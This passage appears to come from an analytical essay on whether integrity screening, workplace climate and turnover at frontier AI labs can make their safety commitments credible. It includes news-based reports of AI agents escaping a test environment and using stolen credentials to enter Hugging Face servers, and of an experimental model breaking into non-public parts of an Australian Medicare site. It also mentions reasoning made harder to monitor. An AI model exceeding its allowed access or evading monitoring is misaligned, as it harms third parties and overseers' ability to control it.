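The Hugging Face breach is part of the background. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment in July and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

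The other part is a suspected leak. On September 1 *The Information* published an article about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that made its reasoning harder to monitor. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, says that OpenAI tried to find the source. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings in September and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin reports that the company found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

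According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a significant breach of trust. A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. The article also quotes an internal memo in which a research leader praised the researchers' work and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not publicly identified the policies or the information involved, and it did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

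The researchers gave their side in an open letter on October 8. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say that they were not the source of the article and that their contacts with outsiders were within the mandates of their jobs. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter says that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
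- Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He says that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations.
- Wang says OpenAI told her it was for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

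The letter does not mention Greenblatt or the Signal chats, which the press described only later. Constantin reports that the researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

Koch and his co-authors argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. On September 12, Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. The contrast is awkward for the company, but a promise to give auditors access doesn't entitle each employee to choose what to tell them. OpenAI also says the misconduct went beyond sharing information with evaluators. All three researchers had publicly called for slower development or raised safety concerns in September, so retaliation is plausible but unproven.

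As of October 11, Bot Mutiny had found no report of an outside review of either account. The main questions are what the researchers told outsiders and whether the rules in force at the time allowed it. The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. That promise would not have settled this dispute, because OpenAI says it already follows that policy.

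### A rule about whom staff may tell

The same acts can look like a breach of trust or like integrity.

| Act | As a breach | As integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Talking often and freely to an outside auditor | The employee gives away secrets that the company has not cleared | The auditor gets the candid answers it needs |
| Using disappearing messages | The employee destroys evidence of what she shared | She protects sensitive conversations in case someone steals her phone |
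| Telling an executive about having opened his email | She admits to reading confidential mail | She admits an accident that nobody else had noticed |

A personality test can't show which of these readings is right, because that depends on what the employer has allowed. OpenAI had an earlier, similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. If a lab hires people for honesty but leaves unclear what they can share, it may dismiss some of them for being honest. Another lab's background check would then show a dismissal for a breach of trust.

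Frontier labs have a legitimate reason for secrecy, because details of a model's design can help a rival or a foreign government. A company can't let hundreds of employees each decide which details are safe to share. The charges against Alfozan can't explain the dismissals, which came first, but they show why security staff would take secret conversations seriously. If the chats had been on a company system, OpenAI and the researchers would at least have had a record to argue about.

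A written rule would have to name the outsiders staff may talk to, the information they may share with each, and the channels they should use. It would also need to specify who decides doubtful cases and how quickly, since an auditor investigating a live incident can't wait a month for an answer. And it should protect staff who promptly report their own accidents, such as opening the wrong email, or others will hide theirs.

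Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear procedures of this kind, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI's memo agreed with the letter's recommendations.

The lab also needs the rule to score interviews. Suppose an interviewer asks the failed-test question, then asks what the candidate would do if the person approving the release ignored the failure. One candidate might say she would call the auditor, and another that she would respect the decision. Interviewers cannot score either answer until the lab has decided whether staff may call the auditor.

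A rule that let staff take concerns only to their own executives would be too narrow to help. Under it, the two employees who warned OpenAI about its monitoring would have had nobody else to tell.

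## How workplace pressure and turnover change what hiring achieved

Workplace pressure and turnover can undo what careful hiring achieved. An employer assesses a candidate once, over a few hours or days, but deadlines, colleagues and managers influence her conduct for as long as she stays. The staff around her also change as people leave and join.

### Bad apples, bad cases and bad barrels

Some people blame an organization's misconduct on a few individuals, and others blame the workplace. Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010), in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, pooled 136 studies to compare these explanations with a third, the nature of the issue. People make worse choices when the harm seems small, unlikely or far away. A falsified safety evaluation fits that description, because nobody can name a victim and the harm may never happen.

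All three causes were related to unethical choices. One of the personal characteristics was Machiavellianism, a cynical readiness to manipulate others for one's own benefit. *Rotten Apples, Bad Barrels and Sticky Situations* (Barends, Capezio and colleagues, 2019), a review for a British professional body for human resources staff, rated its link to unethical choices as moderate, which by the usual convention means a correlation of about .30. At that strength, about 60 of every 100 people in the more Machiavellian half of a group would also be in the worse-behaved half, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

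Employees made less ethical choices where they thought everyone looked after their own interests, and more ethical ones where they thought people cared about others or about rules. Having a code of conduct had no detectable effect, but enforcing one did. An outsider therefore learns little from the fact that a lab has a safety policy, and more from how the lab treats people who break it.

Kish-Gephart and colleagues were surprised to find that several factors predicted actual misconduct better than they predicted people's intentions. Research on whistleblowing had found the opposite. They suggested that people often do wrong on impulse, without weighing the costs and benefits. If so, a situational interview question gives candidates time to think, which they may not have in the rush before a launch.

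One weakness of these comparisons is that they usually rely on employees' accounts of their workplace, and someone who has misbehaved has a motive to describe it as unethical. A lab would also struggle to repeat them on its own staff, who all work in much the same climate. Differences between them would mostly reflect character, even if the climate had made all of them less honest.

In the die-roll experiments, about 15 percent of people who scored one standard deviation above average on Honesty-Humility were willing to lie, compared with about 25 percent of average scorers. Suppose a lab hired only the more honest group, and then deadline pressure doubled everyone's odds of lying. The share of liars would rise to about 26 percent, which would cancel the benefit of hiring. Nobody has measured how much the pressure at a frontier lab changes those odds.

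### Goals that people just miss

Deadlines and targets are a source of pressure. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, had people make words from sets of letters and report their own results, so they could exaggerate. Some had a specific goal and others were only told to do their best. People who missed their goals were more likely to cheat than people told to do their best, even when reaching the goal earned them no money. The effect was particularly strong among people who fell just short.

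At a lab, the equivalent is a model that narrowly fails a safety test in the week it is supposed to ship. Nobody can deny a bad failure, but an engineer can turn a one-question failure into a pass by scoring one doubtful answer generously, and she may not think of this as cheating.

Labs are unlikely to give up goals, since hundreds of studies have shown that specific, challenging ones improve performance. Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge this in *Goals Gone Wild*, but argue that managers set goals too freely and overlook side effects, including cheating and neglect of whatever the goal leaves out. For example, a team with a launch date but no target for evaluation quality has a reason to rush its evaluations.

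Keith (2018) casts some doubt on the link between goals and cheating. The study repeated and extended a different American goal-setting experiment, with 101 participants working on a search task over five rounds under do-your-best goals, steadily high goals or rising goals. The goals did not have the expected effects on unethical behavior, but with only about 34 people per group, the study would usually have missed a difference smaller than about two thirds of a standard deviation.

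*Motivated to disengage* argues that earlier work relied too much on the rewards of reaching a goal, and looks instead at people's commitment to the goal itself. Labs often hire people who care intensely about the work, and they would still have that motive if labs removed launch bonuses.

### Misconduct for the employer's benefit

Some employees lie, hide information or falsify accounts to help their employer. Psychologists call this unethical pro-organizational behavior. Barends and colleagues give price-fixing, accounting fraud and withholding information from the public as examples. Leaving a bad result out of a published safety report to protect the lab would be another.

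Most of the evidence on hiring for integrity concerns counterproductive work behavior, which harms the employer or colleagues. An engineer who would never steal a laptop could score very well for integrity and still hide a model's failed test to help her team. If hiding the result lets the model ship on time, her supervisor may even rate her highly for it.

Loyalty can make people more likely to commit misconduct that benefits their employer. *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons* proposes that people who identify with their employer, or feel well treated by it, may overlook the ethics of an act that helps it. In research that Barends and colleagues reviewed, people who felt at risk of exclusion from their work group were more willing to misbehave on the organization's behalf, but only if they cared about belonging. In two randomized experiments, impulsive people were more likely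 to go along with a supervisor's improper request.

Self-justification had the largest effect of any personal factor in the review. People behaved worse when they had an excuse that made the act look less immoral or its consequences less serious. Frontier labs have an unusually good excuse because they can argue, perhaps correctly, that a delay would let a less careful rival get ahead.

Barends and colleagues included only studies with medium or large effects, so their review is a poor guide to how these effects compare in size with others. It also does not test whether any hiring method predicts misconduct on the employer's behalf. Honesty-Humility seems more likely to predict such misconduct than a test about theft, since it covers sincerity as well as greed, but a sincere person may still trust a manager who says that a result is a false alarm.

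### Whether a safety mission attracts honest people

The best argument for expecting honest staff at a lab is that people choose their employers, and honest people may choose different ones than less honest people do. This argument does not depend on hiring tests.

In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019) found strong evidence from a survey experiment that more honest people were more inclined to enter public service in Denmark, which they describe as the world's least corrupt country. Dishonest people cared more about money and preferred better-paid jobs in the private sector. The Danish state therefore gets a relatively honest workforce partly because of who applies.

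*Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2017) found the reverse in India. Students who cheated on a simple laboratory task were more likely to want government jobs, and students who showed concern for others were less likely to. The same task also predicted corrupt behavior among existing civil servants. Picking the most able applicants would not have changed the average propensity for corruption, which suggests that a lab's demanding technical interviews may not filter out dishonest people.

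The two results are compatible if people are drawn to what a job offers them. A Danish civil servant has little chance of taking bribes and earns less than she might elsewhere, while a corrupt system offers dishonest applicants extra income. A frontier lab's safety mission may attract people who want to protect others, but its salaries and shares also attract people who want to get rich. The Danish pattern gives more reason for confidence in government testing institutes and nonprofit evaluators, which have a similar mission and pay less.

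A mission also attracts people who agree with it, whether or not they follow rules. Neither study looked at technology companies, so a lab that claims its mission attracts honest people would need evidence of its own. It could give the same test of cheating to applicants at several kinds of employer and compare the results.

### Who stays

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider described how organizations fill with similar people. Certain people apply (attraction), the employer picks those who seem to fit (selection), and those who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). Hiring for integrity affects only selection. If people who insist on proper testing keep losing arguments and leave, the workforce can become less scrupulous even though every new hire passes the same screen.

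Suppose that half of a lab's applicants would report a failed test when under pressure, and that careful hiring raises that share to 60 percent among new staff. Suppose also that the lab replaces everyone who leaves.

| Leave each year, among those who would report | Leave each year, among the others | Size of the lab | Long-run share of staff who would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Constant | 60% |
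| 20% | 10% | Constant | 43% |
| 10% | 20% | Constant | 75% |
| 20% | 10% | Doubles every year | 58% |

In the second row, the lab loses its candid employees twice as fast as its other employees. By the sixth year its staff are less candid than its applicants, so it would have done better to hire at random and retain both groups at the same rate. In the third row, careless employees leave faster, so turnover adds to what hiring achieved. Rapid growth hides the loss of candid employees because new hires soon outnumber everyone else, but the share of candid staff will fall once growth slows.

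Outsiders cannot see these rates, so they look at resignations. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he co-led work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. His resignation carries some weight because he knew the company from the inside and gave up a senior job. His move also added to Anthropic's safety staff while reducing OpenAI's.

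Still, one resignation shows only one person's judgment. Colleagues who stayed may have disagreed with him, or agreed but thought they could do more good inside the lab. Even many departures are hard to interpret without a comparison. A lab that loses 8 of its 40 safety researchers in a year has lost 20 percent of them. That rate is alarming if only 5 percent of its other engineers left, but unremarkable if 20 percent of them did, because rivals try to hire both groups.

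A lack of public complaints is even weaker evidence. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing valuable shares. Staff who hold shares they cannot yet sell also have a reason to stay, whatever they think of the testing. Some departures, like the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026, are involuntary. To learn much from turnover, an outsider would need yearly departure rates for safety staff and other technical staff, and interviews that the lab does not control.

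### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Hiring screens often don't reach the senior people who decide whether to keep a promise. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, says the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

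Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026 without that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- It could not tell whether models had crossed its thresholds. They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence of high risk either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the results were.
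- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and the political climate had shifted toward competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. As an example, Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which called its highest security standard "currently not possible".

An Anthropic executive was blunter with *TIME*, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

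The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds a public roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic calls the goals nonbinding and will grade its own progress on them. Every three to six months, the company will also report on the risks its models pose, and outside experts will review those reports in certain circumstances. Anthropic said at the time that its models did not yet require such a review.

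Opinions differ on whether this was a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it was, and that some had concluded lab commitments were worthless. Anthropic had already responded to some of this criticism, saying that it had always planned to revise the policy and chose to do so openly before reaching the higher levels, although it could instead have defined the requirements in a way that made compliance easy.

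Anthropic's openness counts in its favor, because a dishonest company could have kept the promise on paper and quietly reinterpreted it to avoid pausing. But a promise to pause is valuable mainly when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and competition gave Anthropic those reasons. Outsiders who relied on the 2023 commitment got less than they had reason to expect, even though the company explained itself candidly.

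Anthropic's policy change did not require any employee to lie or break a rule. The engineers could have run every test and reported every result accurately, and Anthropic says the ambiguous results were part of the reason for the change. Integrity, in the sense of keeping rules, does little to constrain people with the authority to rewrite them. But integrity may matter more under the new policy, because the risk reports depend on employees describing their company's shortcomings accurately.

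### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model that lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. After having trouble finding the figures, it got into non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*).

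The dates come mostly from emails and messages that a minister later gave to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) set them out in order.

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the Medicare statistics site |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally, after a review of past training and testing |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws |
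| September 11 | Staff at the agency notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach, nine days after the email |

The delay that matters most is the 29 days between OpenAI's own record and its email, because the company did not know about the breach for the first eight weeks. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). The government also handled the matter slowly.

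Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that OpenAI had delayed contacting the affected organizations because it wanted a fuller picture of what had happened, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He apologized and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email.

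Kwon's explanation is plausible. Engineers who care about accuracy dislike announcing something they don't yet understand, and OpenAI was searching an enormous volume of records for similar incidents. But the extra month did not produce an accurate account. In the September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Its later public statement, which Gibson reproduces in part, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. A short notice in August, followed by corrections, would have served Australia better.

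An honest staff could have produced this outcome. Employees looked for past incidents, found this one and wrote it down, as a safety commitment requires. Someone then had to decide when to tell the people affected. A scrupulous person who wanted to confirm every fact might have waited as long as someone hoping to avoid embarrassment. The public record does not show who made the decision or which of these motives they had.

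OpenAI lacked a deadline for reporting incidents. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the inquiry that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". OpenAI says it now notifies affected parties immediately. Both companies told the inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents, which would mean their executives no longer decided when to disclose them.

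## How much assurance the correlations can give

An outsider who relies on a lab's promise wants to know how likely it is that someone on the staff will break it. To calculate this, the outsider needs the validity coefficient and also needs to know how many applicants would misbehave and how many the lab turns away. The simplest calculation ignores whatever happens to people after they start work, which favors the lab.

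### From a correlation to a risk

Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, worked out the method at the Western Electric Company. Psychologists of the time rated a test with a correlation of .50 as only 13% as good as a perfect one, which Taylor and Russell thought too pessimistic. In their example, an employer considers half of its present staff satisfactory. If it hires the 30% of applicants who score best on a test with a correlation of .50, 74% of the new staff will be satisfactory.

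Besides the correlation, the method requires the base rate (here, the share of applicants who would misbehave if hired without screening) and the selection ratio (the share of applicants hired). If an employer must hire nearly every applicant, even a perfect test is of little use.

The model assumes that integrity scores and conduct both follow bell curves and correlate at *r*. Measured in standard deviations from the average, an applicant's conduct is

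conduct = r × score + √(1 − r²) × everything else

"Everything else" includes debts, temptations, luck and any part of a person's character that the test missed. Now suppose that 5% of applicants would commit a serious breach if hired, such as selling model weights or knowingly falsifying a safety test. Nobody knows the real figure. The lowest 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average, so the model counts anyone whose conduct falls below −1.645 as a would-be offender. For an applicant with a given score,

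chance of a breach = Φ((−1.645 − r × score) / √(1 − r²))

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. At a correlation of .15, the chance is 3.5% for someone who scores one standard deviation above the average and 6.5% for someone who scores one below. At .32, the figures are 1.9% and 8.1%.

The remaining risk is the average across everyone the lab hires. The two correlations are Van Iddekinge and colleagues' estimates for misconduct in employee records (.15) and for all evidence of misconduct (.32).

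| Whom the lab hires | Would-be offenders among hires, r = .15 | Would-be offenders among hires, r = .32 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| All but the lowest-scoring tenth | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| The better-scoring half | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| The top-scoring tenth | 2.7% | 1.0% |

Anyone can check these figures with *TaylorRussell*, a package for the statistics program R. The improvement ranges from negligible to fivefold. A lab that cites a test's validity without its selection ratio therefore leaves out information an outsider needs to judge how much the test helps.

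The base rate matters just as much. In Taylor and Russell's tables, a test with a correlation of .30 raises the share of satisfactory staff from 50% to 60% if the employer hires the higher-scoring half of applicants. If 95% of applicants are already satisfactory, the same test raises the share only to 97%. Taylor and Russell were right to be optimistic about modest correlations when selecting for ordinary competence, which many applicants lack. Serious breaches are rare, so testing can raise the share of satisfactory staff much less in absolute terms, although the remaining risk may still be large for a lab that needs nobody to commit one.

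### Everyday diligence

Hiring gives the most assurance about everyday diligence, because the quality of that work depends on the average employee. Suppose that 80% of applicants would run routine safety tests carefully. According to Taylor and Russell's tables, 83% of the better-scoring half would do so if the correlation were .15, and 87% if it were .30. Among the top tenth, the figures would be 87% and 92%.

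On a team of 20 testers, hiring only from the better-scoring half of applicants would thus reduce the number of careless testers from four to about three. The lab can deal with the rest, without knowing who they are, by having colleagues rerun a sample of one another's tests. A modest correlation is worth having here, especially since a questionnaire costs very little compared with an engineer's salary.

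### Fifty people with access

A commitment to keep model weights secure fails if even one person with access sells them. If each of *n* people would commit a breach with probability *p*, and they act independently, then

chance that at least one would = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Hiring rule | 10 people with access | 50 people with access |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 40% | 92% |
| Better half, r = .15 | 32% | 85% |
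| Top tenth, r = .15 | 24% | 75% |
| Better half, r = .32 | 22% | 71% |
| Top tenth, r = .32 | 10% | 41% |

In a group of 50 people, a test with a correlation of .15 barely changes the chance that someone would commit a serious breach. Even the most favorable combination leaves that chance at 41%. A lab could get the same result without a test by cutting the number of people with access from 50 to 10.

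The result depends heavily on the assumed base rate. If only 1% of applicants would commit a serious breach, the chance that an unscreened group of 50 includes such a person is 39%. Hiring the top-scoring half of applicants at a correlation of .15 lowers it to 29%, and hiring the top tenth at .32 lowers it to 6%. Someone who believes serious breaches are this rare could therefore find the assurance adequate, but that conclusion would depend as much on the assumed base rate as on the test.

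For a group of 50 hires to have less than a 5% chance of including a would-be offender, no more than about one hire in 1,000 could be one. If 5% of applicants were would-be offenders and a lab hired only the top-scoring tenth, it would need a test with a correlation of about .56 to reach that rate. The estimates near this figure rely mostly on employees' own admissions.

People in the same workplace don't act independently. Suppose that in half of all labs the climate is bad and 9% of staff would commit a breach, while in the other half only 1% would. The average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one offender among 50 people falls from 92% to 69%, because the offenders cluster in the bad labs. This gives little assurance to an outsider who doesn't know which kind of lab she is dealing with, since the chance in a bad one is 99%.

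### Ten witnesses

Where one report is enough, the same formula works in the lab's favor. Suppose ten people see a manager sign off on a test that was never run, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − .7¹⁰, or about 97%. A lab might reasonably conclude that having many witnesses matters more than having employees who are unusually willing to report.

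But witnesses often have the same reason to keep quiet. They may have the same manager, hold shares in the same company, or remember the same colleague who lost her job. Suppose each witness would report with a probability of 55% when people feel safe and 5% when they are afraid, and each condition holds half of the time. The average is still 30%.

| How the ten witnesses decide | Chance that at least one reports |
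|---|---|
| Independently, 30% each | 97% |
| 55% each when they feel safe, 5% each when afraid | 70% |
| All report or all keep quiet | 30% |

In the middle row, the chance is nearly 100% when people feel safe and 40% when they are afraid. Almost all the failures therefore happen in workplaces where people are afraid, which is where reports matter most.

Better hiring can't do much about this, even if integrity tests predicted reporting as well as they predict misconduct, which nobody has shown. By Taylor and Russell's tables, hiring the higher-scoring half of applicants would raise a 30% chance of reporting to 34% at a correlation of .15 and to 38% at .30. The chance that at least one of ten independent witnesses reports would then rise from 97% to 98% or 99%. If the witnesses were frightened and each had only a 5% chance of reporting, the same hiring would raise that to 6% or 7%, and the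 group's chance from 40% to 46% or 52%. If the lab instead tripled each frightened witness's chance of reporting, for example with an anonymous channel that they trusted, the group's chance would be 80%.

If managers dismiss half of the problems that staff report, fewer than half of all problems get corrected, even when each has ten independent witnesses.

### Honest people who fail

Screening for a rare offense also rejects many honest people. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants would commit a serious breach. If a lab hires the higher-scoring half on a test with a correlation of .15, it turns away 31 of the 50, along with 469 honest people. With a correlation of .32, it turns away 38 offenders and 462 honest people. In both cases, more than nine in ten of the rejected applicants are honest.

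In the best-known illustration, from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee of scientists imagined giving a polygraph test to 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. They assumed the test had an accuracy index of .90, meaning that a spy would look more suspicious than a loyal employee nine times out of ten. The committee thought real polygraph screening was less accurate.

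| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Lenient, to spare loyal staff | 2 | 39 | 8 |

An employer can choose between these errors but can't avoid both. The lenient setting misses eight of the ten spies, even though it classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly.

Integrity tests would do worse. Under the bell-curve model, an employer would have to fail about 3,900 of the 10,000 employees to catch eight of the ten spies if the correlation were .32, and about 6,300 if it were .15.

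The committee also warned that too much faith in the polygraph could give officials and the public a false sense of security and lead agencies to relax other precautions. A lab that advertised the integrity of its staff could make the same mistake, for instance by leaving more people with access to model weights than it otherwise would.

OTA warned in 1990 that integrity tests, too, would reject many honest people. Test publishers replied that employers would still benefit from a more honest workforce. The 1993 article *"Integrity testing" for personnel selection* argued that even on the most charitable assumptions, the tests would label too many honest people as potential thieves.

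OTA was especially worried about people who fail repeatedly. A reliable test gives a person similar scores each time, so an honest applicant who fails at one company will probably fail at the next. If scores on two occasions correlate at .80, someone who scores in the lower half the first time has about an 80% chance of doing so again. Interviewers make mistakes too, but they are less likely to make the same ones. If their judgments correlate at .30, the chance of a second rejection is about 60%. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a researcher who failed the same kind of test at all of them could lose her profession.

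A low integrity score also carries a stigma. A low score in arithmetic may steer someone toward a different job, but no employer wants dishonest staff. OTA even suggested that people wrongly penalized as dishonest might decide they have nothing to lose by behaving dishonestly.

Some of these harms would arise anyway. A lab with 500 jobs and 1,000 applicants must turn away 500 people whatever method it uses, and rejecting them by integrity score is at least slightly better than a lottery. The more serious problem for the lab is that it may reject its best engineering applicants.

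### What technical hiring leaves over

A frontier lab with 1,000 applicants for 20 jobs hires only 2% of them, but it mostly uses that selectivity to find technical skill. How selective it can be about integrity depends on how much choice remains among the applicants who are skilled enough.

Suppose skill and integrity are unrelated, and the lab applies a technical standard before it looks at integrity scores. The base rate of serious breaches is again 5%.

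| Applicants who meet the technical standard | Share of them the lab hires | Would-be offenders, r = .15 | Would-be offenders, r = .32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 40 | 50% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| 25 | 80% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| 20 | 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The lab hires 20 of 1,000 people in every row. If it insists on the 20 best engineers, its integrity test has no effect.

A lab can reduce the risk much further by giving up a little skill. Instead of applying a technical standard first, it could add the two scores together, giving skill three times the weight of integrity. Its hires would then average 2.30 standard deviations above the applicant mean in skill, compared with 2.42 if it selected on skill alone. The share of would-be offenders would fall from 5% to 3.9% at a correlation of .15, and to 2.9% at .32. These figures assume 50 applicants for every job. For a specialist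 post with three qualified candidates in the world, the same approach would barely reduce the risk.

An outsider who hears that a lab screens for integrity should ask how often a poor result has led the lab to reject someone it badly wanted. If this has never happened, the screening has not affected the lab's decisions about the candidates it wanted most.

### Adding more methods

A lab could use a questionnaire, a structured interview and a call to a former colleague, and hope that each catches what the others miss. How much this helps depends on how much the methods overlap. If *k* methods each correlate at *r* with conduct and at *q* with one another, the best combination of them has a correlation of

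R = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)q))

If several methods each have a validity of .15 and correlate at .30 with one another, combining two would give a validity of .19, and combining three would give .21. Even an unlimited number would give only .27, because each added method overlaps more with those already used. If 5% of applicants are would-be offenders and the lab hires the better-scoring half, the share of would-be offenders among those hired would be 3.8% with one method, 3.3% with three, and 2.8% with infinitely many.

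Adding a different kind of evidence therefore helps more than adding more of the same kind. In the study by Heimann and colleagues, adding an interview to a questionnaire and a reasoning test raised the combined correlation with rule-following from .19 to .26. If those correlations held for serious breaches, the interview would lower the share of would-be offenders among the better-scoring half of candidates from 3.5% to 2.9%.

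Some selection methods add nothing to prediction when combined with others. Berry, Lievens and colleagues recalculated how six common selection methods relate to one another and to job performance in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*. They concluded that an employer who drops cognitive ability tests generally loses little or no validity. Because they measured validity against job performance, the result doesn't show which methods a lab could drop when predicting misconduct.

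Many employers require applicants to pass every test separately rather than adding the scores together, and this quickly reduces the number of eligible people. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to software for such calculations, gives an example with two tests that correlate at .30 with each other and at .40 and .35 with success at work. Half of the applicants pass each test, but only 30% pass both. Among those who pass both, the share of successful employees rises from 50% to 71%. Ranking everyone on the best-weighted total and hiring the top 30% would give about 72%, so requiring a pass on each test brings no extra benefit.

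Another approach is to use a cheap test to decide whom to investigate more closely. Doctors do this when they follow a positive screening result with a more accurate test. The National Research Council recommended that agencies, if they used polygraphs at all, treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. It saw good theoretical grounds for combining screening methods but found no serious studies of how well the combinations work. For a lab, the follow-up might be several long conversations with people who have worked with the candidate. That would spare many honest applicants from rejection, but it would not catch dishonest applicants who had passed the first test.

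### Common misconduct and grave acts

All of these figures use correlations measured for common misconduct. Selling model weights is too rare for anyone to have correlated it with a test score, so the calculations rely on the assumption that it lies further along the same scale as common misconduct.

Perhaps people who sell secrets are just extreme cases of people who pad their expenses. If so, that helps the lab, because in the bell-curve model selection removes a larger share of offenders when the offense is rarer. At a correlation of .32, hiring the better-scoring half of applicants cuts a base rate of 5% roughly in half, but cuts a base rate of 1% to 0.37%, a reduction of almost two thirds.

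People who steal model weights may be a different kind of person from those who commit minor misconduct at work. Someone might steal weights out of political conviction, or because a foreign government has threatened her family, without ever having been late for work. The National Research Council raised a similar doubt about polygraph questions when it asked whether past drug use predicts future spying.

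Suppose half of all serious breaches come from people of generally low integrity, and half from people whose reasons are unrelated to their test scores. Hiring the top tenth at a correlation of .32 would reduce the risk from the first group from 2.5% to about 0.5% and leave the risk from the second at 2.5%. Would-be offenders would then make up about 3% of hires rather than 1%, and the chance of having at least one among 50 people with access would be 78% instead of 41%. No lab has had enough breaches to show which assumption is closer to the truth, so the 41% is best read as the result for a favorable case.

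### Work that AI systems do

Hiring methods assess only people, and AI systems now do much of a lab's work. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its planned public share sale, its AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

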